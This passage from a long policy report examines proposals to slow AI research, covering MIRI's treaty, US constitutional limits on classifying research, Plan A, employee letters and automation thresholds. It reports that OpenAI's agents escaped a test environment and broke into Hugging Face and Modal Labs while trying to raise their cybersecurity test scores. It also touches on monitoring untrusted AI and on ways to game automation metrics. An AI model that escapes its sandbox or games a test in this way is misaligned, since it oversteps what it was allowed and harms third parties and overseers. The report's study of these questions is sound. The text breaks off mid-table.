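Scher and colleagues reply that the current race is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give countries time to create institutions that could prevent this. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts publication on nuclear weapons. To limit abuse, they suggest defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and involving several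 countries.

This reply assumes that somebody could build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which MIRI thinks is very unlikely with present methods. It is therefore aimed mainly at readers who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI. It also compares the treaty only with an unrestricted race. A third option, limiting chips without monitoring researchers, would create less risk of abuse, although MIRI expects such limits to fail eventually.

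The proposed safeguards are also weak. A researcher's own government would oversee interviews, which offers some protection against foreign officials but none against that government. Because the definition of banned research is vague and officials can change it, a government could accuse an inconvenient scientist of breaking the rules, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the charge was true.

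Scher's 2026 paper includes some measures more intrusive than anything in Article IX, such as monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secured offices without personal phones, sting operations, and lie detectors. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening, but thinks even weak signals could prompt further investigation. If officials tested 5,000 researchers, ten of whom were breaking the rules, with a test that was right 90% of the time, it would flag nine of the ten, along with 499 innocent people.

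Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, but says whistleblower schemes carry much less of this risk. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues planned a follow-up post on authoritarianism. As of September 2026, MIRI's blog listed posts on secret projects and on countries outside the agreement, but none on authoritarianism.

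### When AI systems do the research

Article IX relies mostly on monitoring people, so it would become less effective if AI systems took over their work. Until then, a secret project needs both experts and chips, and inspectors might find it by looking for either. Scher says that once AI can do the research, a project needs only chips. An AI system is also much easier to copy than an expert, and some smaller models can run on consumer hardware.

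MIRI wrote in 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the field much by themselves. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies. The treaty would not remove existing models, and it assumes that people will keep using those with public weights because governments could not realistically stop them.

Monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher suggests that data centres could automatically check what their AI systems are working on, or run only approved models. Companies already use similar checks to stop customers from misusing their products. Proving to a rival government that the checks cover every relevant chip would be harder.

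A treaty could also try to prevent developers from building AI that is good at research. Scher gives the example of limiting computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and capping the model's score on tests of AI research ability. But testers can't yet establish the full extent of a model's abilities, so a low score would not prove that it was safe to allow.

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest challenge, because AI systems could think up new methods and test them there. MIRI chose its limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters mainly with training runs in mind. Governments might have to lower it if a cluster of that size could run AI systems capable of doing the banned research.

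## Classifying and licensing AI research under United States law

MIRI's treaty would require each country to pass laws against the research it bans, and in the United States those laws would have to withstand court challenges. Mark and Scher examine how American judges might treat approval regulation for AI models and classification of AI research. They consider both policies sound but expect each to face a different legal obstacle.

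### One discovery under two laws

Suppose a researcher at an American university finds a training method that halves the compute needed for a given capability. She has tested it on eight H100 GPUs and wants to present it at a conference and post her code online.

Approval regulation would let her do both, because it would apply to models rather than research. Hagen would need permission only if she used her method to train a model the law covered. A company that adopted the method would have to show that the resulting model was safe.

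Licensing could still come close to regulating research. Mark and Scher suggest that certification should begin while a developer is still planning a model, so officials might learn about a new method before anyone had used it at scale. If the officials refused permission, the developer could not use the method in that model, but Hagen could still publish it.

If her method were classified, Hagen could face the same penalties for publishing it as for leaking any other official secret. She could not present it, post the code or explain it to colleagues who lack security clearance. However, a company with cleared staff could use the method to train more capable models. Classification would therefore slow the spread of new methods more than it would slow the leading developers. That would serve one of the purposes Mark and Scher give for it, keeping American methods away from rival countries,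 but it would not satisfy campaigners who want the leading developers to stop.

### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act makes some information secret as soon as it exists, whereas most government secrets begin when an official marks a document "Confidential", "Secret" or "Top Secret". This "restricted data" covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule also applies to private citizens.

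Under a similar law for AI, Hagen's method might become secret when she wrote it down, before she knew whether it worked. A physicist can usually tell that a calculation concerns a bomb, but Hagen could not tell in advance how much compute her method would save. A definition based on efficiency would therefore leave her unsure which of her notes were secret. Classifying results one at a time would be clearer, but a paper might reach thousands of readers before officials acted.

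Nuclear secrecy began with scientists rather than governments. Before the United States entered the war, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld results that might help Germany build a bomb. Probably the most important was a measurement showing that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

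Mark and Scher suggest that the later, compulsory secrecy may also have helped, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and no other group is known to have one. That is weak evidence that secrecy helped, because uranium and plutonium are also very hard to get. They accept that the physical barriers to building AI are much lower.

Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that private companies could build nuclear power stations. It let officials share restricted data with industry and declassify information if release posed no "undue risk". The 1946 law had allowed declassification only if release would not harm national defence and security at all. Congress also told officials to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" on which scientific progress depends.

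Patent law offers a narrower precedent. A 1917 statute let the Commissioner of Patents keep certain privately developed inventions secret, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives officials a similar power today. But a patent office reviews only the inventions that people try to patent. Hagen wants to publish her method, and a company would often prefer to keep such a method as a trade secret.

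### Whether an algorithm counts as speech

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, so a court would first ask whether Hagen's method is speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government still classified encryption as a weapon under its export rules.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The Arms Export Control Act required a licence, which Bernstein argued prevented him from teaching his algorithm, discussing it at conferences or publishing it in journals. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that his software was speech. As Mark and Scher read the later appeal, the judges did not extend that protection to object code, the machine-readable form, because it gives instructions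 to a computer rather than ideas to people. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts.

In *Junger v. Daley*, a similar case in 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

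Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one, so weights are more like object code. The government could therefore stop a company from releasing a model more easily than it could stop Hagen from explaining how to train one. Her academic setting would strengthen her case, since American courts have long protected academic freedom. The same research at a company would probably still count as speech, though courts might protect it less.

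The government has done better in court when it has restricted software because of what the software does. In 2008 a judge upheld an indictment for illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although the defendant argued that code is speech. Courts have also upheld limits on computer files for making untraceable guns. Officials might use these cases to restrict Hagen's code, but a competent engineer could rewrite the program from the words and equations in her paper. To contain the method, officials would have to stop the paper as well.

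### Stopping publication in advance

A court order blocking publication of a research paper would be a classic prior restraint, which is presumed unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people.

That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified Defense Department study of the Vietnam War. Although the study was classified, the government still needed a court order to block publication. Similarly, if officials classified Hagen's work as secret, they would have to get a court order to stop her from publishing it. Otherwise, they could only prosecute her afterwards.

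The government did win such an order in *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979. The magazine planned to publish an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". A district judge blocked it, reasoning that the information could endanger the right to life, and free speech along with it. Then a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case, and no higher court ruled on it.

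Mark and Scher know of no other case in which a court directly addressed how the First Amendment applies to information that is born secret. The born-secret rule remains in force, but its only constitutional support is one trial judge's decision about a hydrogen bomb. The case also shows a practical weakness of such orders, because the judge restrained one magazine and the information came out elsewhere.

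Licensing raises a milder problem. Courts call a licence to speak an administrative prior restraint. They allow it if the law sets clear standards for granting or refusing permission, officials decide promptly, applicants can appeal to a court, and the government justifies any refusal. A licensing system for AI could include all four safeguards. If a court found that the rules had nothing to do with the content of speech, it would not require these safeguards.

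A safety-test requirement might not be content-neutral, because testers judge a language model largely by the text it produces. A rule against instructions for making biological weapons, for example, regulates content. The government would then face "strict scrutiny", meaning that it would have to prove that the rule served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary. For a content-neutral rule, it would only have to show a substantial connection to an important interest.

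Even under strict scrutiny, courts may let the government act against dangers that have not yet arrived. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations on the government's terrorist list. The justices did not require proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect a similar argument to work for AI licensing, especially if the government emphasises biological weapons rather than loss of control. The same uncertain danger might therefore be enough to refuse a company a licence but not to stop Hagen's paper.

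### Authority from Congress and a fast agency

No American agency has clear power to license frontier models or classify AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to settle questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a question, because private investors put more than $100 billion into AI in 2024. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

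President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. Nobody challenged the order in court while it was in force. Mark and Scher still consider the law a risky basis for restrictions, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of important goods, not to keep products or research from the public. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, such as the one Sanders and Casar proposed in 2026.

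The new agency would then have to write rules quickly. Under normal procedures, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a draft. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or longer for a complex rule, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. With a 60-day comment period, these steps could take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would halve in that time. At Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year, it would fall to less than a quarter.

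Collecting information could take longer still. An agency normally needs separate approval to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say the approval can take up to 208 days, though the stages they list add up to 268.

Agencies can sometimes skip the comment period, for instance when a rule concerns military or foreign affairs or when they have "good cause". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government used the good-cause exception to issue rules that let it revoke the licences of pilots it considered a security risk, and a court upheld this. But a judge blocked the government's mask requirement for public transport during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because officials had misused the exception. Mark and Scher want Congress to explicitly exempt AI licensing and classification rules from the comment period.

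These exemptions could create new legal problems. A licensing system needs clear standards to satisfy the First Amendment, and courts can strike down any rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". If officials rewrote the criteria every few months without hearing from the public, a company that lost its application could argue that nobody had known what the standard was. Without a comment period, outside experts would also have less chance to find mistakes.

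### Hearings for developers and researchers

Procedural due process requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. This usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing the importance of what the person would lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government.

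The law gives more protection to a developer that has a licence than to one that only hopes to get one. In a 1972 case, a university did not renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing, because the contract promised him nothing beyond that year. Mark and Scher therefore suggest AI licences that expire unless the developer renews them, and a law that states exactly when a developer gains a right to continue.

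The government would normally have to hold a hearing before taking away a current licence. Georgia used to suspend the driving licences of uninsured motorists who had been in accidents, unless they put up money to cover possible claims. The Supreme Court ruled against the state in 1971 because it did not first consider whether the motorists were at fault. An AI company could expect similar protection, except in an emergency. Courts have long let officials seize diseased food before hearing from its owner, and Mark and Scher think judges would give the government at least as much freedom to stop a dangerous AI model.

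They discuss Hagen's position under classification only briefly, and suggest that officials could copy the declassification procedures of the 1954 nuclear law. In practice, she might find it hard to challenge a secrecy order. Her best witnesses would be other specialists who could testify that the method was harmless, but she could not legally show it to them unless they had clearance.

Mark and Scher conclude that the strict test for prior restraint is the main obstacle to classification, and that slow rulemaking is the main obstacle to licensing. Congress can fix the licensing problem by passing a law, but it can't change the First Amendment that way. They therefore advise against blanket bans on research and would limit classification to results that pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

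Under that limit, the government could not restrict modest improvements, since it could hardly call a method that cuts compute by 20% an immediate threat to the nation. A discovery as important as the transformer would be a better candidate for restriction, but its importance might become clear only after publication. MIRI's draft treaty, whose notes also cite the Atomic Energy Act, would restrict far more research than this test seems to allow.

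### The Gladstone plan of 2024

An earlier proposal, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), combined licensing with possible limits on publication. In October 2022 the US State Department invited bids for a report on the risks of advanced AI, and Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the technology, won the $250,000 contract. The resulting action plan drew on 13 months of work and conversations with more than 200 people. Its first page notes that the views are not those of the State Department. It warns that people could turn advanced AI into a weapon and that its developers could lose control of it.

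The report recommended that Congress create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to write rules and license the development and deployment of AI. Congress would also establish criminal and civil liability for AI harms, which could include emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. Time obtained the report before publication and wrote in *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* that companies would need permission to train and deploy models above one compute threshold. Training above a second, higher threshold would be illegal.

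The plan was slightly more tentative about restricting the publication of models. It recommended that the government "urgently" consider making it illegal to release the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for violations.

Harris and colleagues were more tentative still about capabilities research. They thought that better algorithms might eventually make controls on chips impractical, so they suggested that the new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient. They conceded that this might harm the American AI industry and might prove impossible, partly because such research often takes place outside the largest companies. They gave the example of FlashAttention, a faster way to run the attention step in a transformer.

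Harris and colleagues base the plan's thresholds on "breakout" time, which is how long a group would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing ones. Their example rules aim for a breakout time of at least 18 months to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, under worst-case assumptions. If algorithms became three times as efficient over the next year, a group with the same chips would need only six months.

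Critics focused on the licensing thresholds and the limits on open models. One reviewer supported the general structure but thought the thresholds were far too low, because the example ban began at 10^25 FLOP and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that. Gladstone replied that the thresholds were all only examples, because any fixed number could soon be out of date, and that regulators should choose their own. The reviewer accepted the correction but thought readers would treat the examples as proposals anyway.

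Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs without an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on releasing large models would move the open-source community to Europe. The same question applies to research papers, because an American secrecy law would not stop a laboratory in Paris from publishing a method classified in the United States.

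Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, said he considered open-source software very good for the world and had looked hard for alternatives to restricting it. He argued that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights, and that a company can never take back a release. His brother Jeremie, the chief executive, said they loved Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, but not when the possible damage was this large. He feared that without restrictions, a catastrophe might shut down AI research for everyone.

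The government did not follow the plan's advice on open models. The NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence to justify restricting the release of model weights, though it wanted to keep that option for future models. If Mark and Scher are right that weights are easier to restrict than papers, officials who lacked the evidence to restrict weights would have had little chance of defending a secrecy order on an algorithm.

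### Whether a disputed danger can be immediate

A judge who applied the Pentagon Papers test to Hagen's method would have to trace a long series of events in which another group reads the paper, obtains chips, trains a more capable model, and loses control of it or misuses it. Experts disagree about how likely that outcome is. Mark and Scher admit that no clear precedent allows the government to block publication because of a speculative risk, even of human extinction. In the *Progressive* case, by contrast, everybody knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

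They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. Government lawyers can now also cite incidents from 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. These incidents are good evidence that a finished model can cause harm, but much weaker evidence that publishing a particular training method would directly cause harm, which the government would have to prove.

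The main reply is that waiting for proof could be fatal. American regulators have often acted only after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration, for example, in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher argue that people might not get a second chance after losing control of an AI system smarter than they were. That is a good reason for Congress to act early, but it does not make a possible future harm immediate under existing law. A judge persuaded by the argument would have to extend the *Progressive* decision well beyond its facts.

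The government could avoid some of the difficulty by licensing models but not papers. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so researchers could also agree among themselves to withhold dangerous results, as Szilard's colleagues did. Voluntary secrecy would be harder to arrange now because tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences and many researchers' careers depend on what they publish.

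### What secrecy would cost

Even a lawful classification system might not prevent leaks. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret assessments of the war in Ukraine in an online chat room. He later pleaded guilty, but the documents had already spread. Prosecutors often avoid bringing such cases to trial because they might have to reveal more secrets in court. Leaking an algorithm would be especially damaging, since a few pages might be enough for anyone with suitable chips to use it.

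Effective secrecy would create a different problem, because safety researchers need to know how developers build their models. If Hagen's method made models more likely to deceive their users, for example, outside researchers might find the cause by studying the training procedure, but not if it were secret. The Germans' wartime mistake about graphite went uncorrected partly because the scientists who had the right answer kept it to themselves. They meant to keep it from the Germans, but a classified AI programme could leave its own country's safety researchers with similar mistakes.

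Classifying AI research could also harm public debate. Howard Morland, who wrote the *Progressive* article, later complained that the born-secret rule extends to the use of nuclear weapons and so limits discussion of the only public policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk. Voters might likewise have to judge an AI programme without knowing what its developers had discovered.

Supporters of classification can reply that the government could clear safety researchers to see the secret work, which could give some of them more access than they have now. They can also point out that the 1954 law allowed officials to release information once it no longer posed an undue risk. The leading companies already keep many of their methods private, so outsiders would lose less than they would have a decade ago.

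If the government classified AI research, officials would choose who received clearance to see it, and they might not choose its harshest critics. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who would have trouble qualifying. The government could instead classify only the training method and let outsiders publish tests of the finished model, but the outsiders might then discover that a model was dangerous without being able to find out why.

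## Proposals to slow AI research without banning it

Mark and Scher advise against blanket bans on AI research. Several proposals from 2026 would instead let companies keep improving AI, but more slowly or with less help from AI systems. They range from a treaty that would delay superintelligence by about ten years to a two-week wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own.

### How Plan A would slow algorithmic progress

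The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group wants the final stretch of AI development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, Axios reported when the plan came out.

Plan A begins with chips, as MIRI's treaty does. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips.

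Unlike most others, the plan then lets training runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms. Regulators would steer companies to get most of their improvement from more computing power because, the authors argue, nobody can take back an idea once it has spread. Where regulators did allow better methods, they would favour ones that are hard to copy. A huge library of practice tasks for training, or software built around particular chips, is much harder to pass on than a new model design, which can spread in a short paper.

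Gundlach and colleagues' findings count against this division, because larger training runs make scale-dependent methods easier to discover. One reader of the plan pointed out that abundant computing power would also make any unexpected breakthrough more dangerous. Someone who had worked on Plan A for months preferred the reverse, with governments heavily restricting the chip supply and letting algorithm research continue. He thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

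Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify that it did, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. No global regulator would approve research. The governments would agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. They would also prohibit rapid improvement driven by automated research, and the AI systems they released to the public would be deliberately made bad at AI research.

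Under Plan A, governments would watch the research and discuss anything that worried them, and might then agree to ban it. The plan has no list of forbidden methods like the one in MIRI's treaty. Some of these decisions would involve awkward trade-offs. For example, a new design might make AI more capable by learning more from less data, but also safer by being easier for people to understand.

### Publishing almost everything

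The AI Futures Project recommends "total research transparency", which is nearly the opposite of classifying new algorithms to keep them secret. Companies would do their experiments and training in special research data centres. Almost all the code, documentation and results would be public, and anyone could buy computing time at the centres to run experiments on the latest models. Model weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay inside the centres.

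The authors considered two more restrictive arrangements and made rough guesses about how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each.

| Arrangement | What may leave the research site | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, finished models, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
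| Algorithmic security | Finished models, but no researchers and very little information | About 14% |

The authors, who say they are not security experts, prefer the leakiest arrangement because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If only company employees and a few officials understood the latest methods, the officials would depend on advice from the companies they regulated. With open research, academics and rival companies could check a developer's claims, and a company trying to break the rules would have to fool all of them.

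Openness might also slow research by making it less profitable. Today's models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which helps people notice when something is wrong. A company may still have reason to develop models that reason in a form nobody can read, in case a rival does so first. Under Plan A, the company could see whether any rival was doing this, and it would have to share any advantage it gained.

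One critic thought the plan had this backwards. He argued that most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing their ideas freely, as Google did with the transformer, so the best way to slow it would be to penalize sharing new methods. One of the plan's authors replied that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system was safe, though he was open to them if governments had the will and could limit the harm.

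Secrecy would also create a problem between governments. The critic favoured a version in which Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and American ones in Chinese laboratories. Another participant pointed out that if those laboratories found an extremely efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know it, and either could use it in secret. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad, and said that the main benefit of secrecy was delay.

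### How the slowdown ends

In the story, the United States and China reach their agreement in the late 2020s, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. Companies start training stronger models again in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they pause when their systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people.

Governments would then put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Because the systems might not be trustworthy, they would run in guarded data centres, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. Alexander concedes that these precautions would not contain a true superintelligence, which is why the pause comes first.

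Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems final control over a few things, such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this timing is mainly for the sake of the story. He would let the trusted systems take until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure that the next step was safe. He also describes the pause as lasting about ten years, which would take it past 2040, so the date in the title is only a guess about when researchers will have solved alignment.

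### When two regulators disagree

Plan A gives an example of how governments might decide which research to ban. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in "continual learning", which would let an AI system learn on the job from small amounts of data. Chinese regulators think the work is fine. American regulators want to ban it because companies check a model's safety before release, and a model that kept learning afterwards could gain abilities that nobody had checked. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies in the United States.

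*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, uses this example to argue that the plan is only half an agreement. Countries normally sign treaties to settle in advance how they will handle disputes, but here the procedure is a shouting match between two presidents. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The stakes would be very high, since under Plan A each country could destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own.

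A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. He thought open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise in each case. The critic answered that leaders in Washington and Beijing might refuse to sign something so open-ended. He added that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI result was dangerous.

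Continual learning is also a fairly easy case, because everyone notices it. Suppose a lenient Chinese regulator approves a paper on a data selection method that makes training 5% more efficient. No president would make a phone call about that, but ten such papers would together raise efficiency by about 63%. American companies could read the papers too, so the more lenient regulator could end up setting the pace in both countries. Even a quick ban would come too late to keep a published result from secret projects.

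The critic also doubted that China would want the deal. The authors expect China to fear falling behind, but the critic put the American lead at only about eight months and thought it might shrink. The author conceded that a smaller lead would weaken China's reasons for signing, but said it would strengthen America's. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls domestic regulation in the United States an especially uncertain part of the plan.

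### Whether a longer halt has an exit plan

The treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose has no end date. It would keep the halt in place until AI development could proceed without risking extinction, instability between countries, or misuse. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of halt "Plan S", for "shut it all down", but mainly recommends the shorter Plan A.

Alexander argues against a very long halt because the agreement would probably collapse before anyone had made good use of it. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could also use them to develop dangerous AI, which the AI Futures Project calculates would take more than a decade. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a small laboratory could train a dangerous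 system. If the treaty failed after 50 years, the race would start again and the delay would have achieved little. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Not all of his examples support a short treaty. He says the agreements limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, which is longer than Plan A needs and about as long as some supporters of a halt want.

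A supporter of Plan S replied that the extra time could be used to make people smarter. He thought alignment might be far harder than Plan A assumes, perhaps as far beyond present knowledge as a Moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. People with enhanced intelligence might solve it or find ways to delay superintelligence for even longer. He preferred to leave most decisions about the exit to those wiser people.

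One of Plan A's authors thought that raising the intelligence of the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60. If only a small group became much smarter, some of them might build superintelligence sooner. But he agreed that the world could become better prepared in other ways, such as through better public understanding of AI or rules that made developers prove their systems safe.

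The complaint that a long halt has no exit plan is partly right. MIRI's treaty sets a condition for ending the halt, and its supporters have ideas about how to meet it, but no schedule. Plan A has a schedule, but it depends on AI systems as capable as the best human scientists doing honest alignment research while people keep them under control. If that failed, Plan A's pause would also have to continue, and it would start to look like MIRI's halt.

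The two camps are closer than they seem from this argument. One author of Plan A wrote that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be better. As of December 2026, the AI Futures Project advises pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate either plan with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the AI companies asked for much less than either plan. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had led the company to pause training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as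 momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, on 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signatures that day, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

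In an open letter, more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the American government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the government would help build the tools in case a slowdown became necessary. The workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought even people who opposed it should take it as evidence that many employees expected automated research to speed up soon and were terrified of the result.

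The signatories worried about automated research combined with intense competition. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so each has a reason to continue even if its staff would prefer to slow down. Tools that let companies and countries check on one another could reduce that pressure, but a government with such tools would still need to decide when to use them.

### Thresholds for automated research

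The Institute for Progress took up that question nine days after the letter, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper identified three claims behind the employees' request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that preparing the option of a slowdown is a good response. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary for general readers by Fist, Khan and colleagues, found empirical support, with reservations, for rapid progress toward full automation.

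They call their recommendations "low-regret", meaning governments should have little reason to regret adopting them even if the danger turns out to be smaller than many people fear. One recommendation is that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks of automated research and on technical methods of verification.

Under IFP's proposed slowdown, each risky kind of automated research would have its own threshold, and a company that passed one would have incentives to move resources to applications, safety or resilience. ControlAI would instead prohibit AI systems from improving other AI systems at any level.

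Thresholds require measurements, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures since IFP's report came out. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had its own models rate the work to produce these estimates.

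In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks from its staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that runs models for users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

Neither number would make a good legal threshold by itself. If a law set the limit at half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI would have been just under the limit in October and, at its recent rate of improvement, would probably have passed it within weeks. But OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that staff chose to give to agents. If researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, the success rate could stay flat while automation increased. A company close to the limit could also lower its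 score by giving its agents a few tasks they could not do.

Anthropic's measure has a different weakness, because it depends on what counts as "leading" a piece of research. As with ControlAI's rule, a company could stay within a limit by having people formally approve AI systems' work. Using the company's own models as judges adds another source of error. Outside inspectors would at least need to see the underlying records and repeat some of the ratings.

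The wide range in OpenAI's results supports IFP's decision to set separate levels for different activities. An AI system that monitors a training run and reports faults seems much less worrying than one that invents a training method and tests it on its own. A limit based on a single average would treat them alike, and could stop a company from automating the safer work while still allowing the more dangerous kind.

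Moving resources to applications might also slow research less than IFP hopes. If a company's engineers stop designing training methods and instead build a better coding assistant for customers, its researchers can use that assistant too. IFP would therefore need to look at what people did with the results as well as which department they worked in.

### Anthropic's wait and training delay

Anthropic has started to slow some of its own work voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

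Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include a waiting period to give people time to study each new model before it helps build the next. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. He accepts that AI companies have long used models to help improve other models, for example by writing code to filter training data, and the waiting period would still allow such ordinary uses. The danger he wants to prevent is AI systems building their successors without any human involvement or understanding.

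Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader of the post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is close to what IFP would encourage.

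The AI Futures Project used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much time these steps would gain. Lifland reports median results and stresses that the results for the longer wait are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
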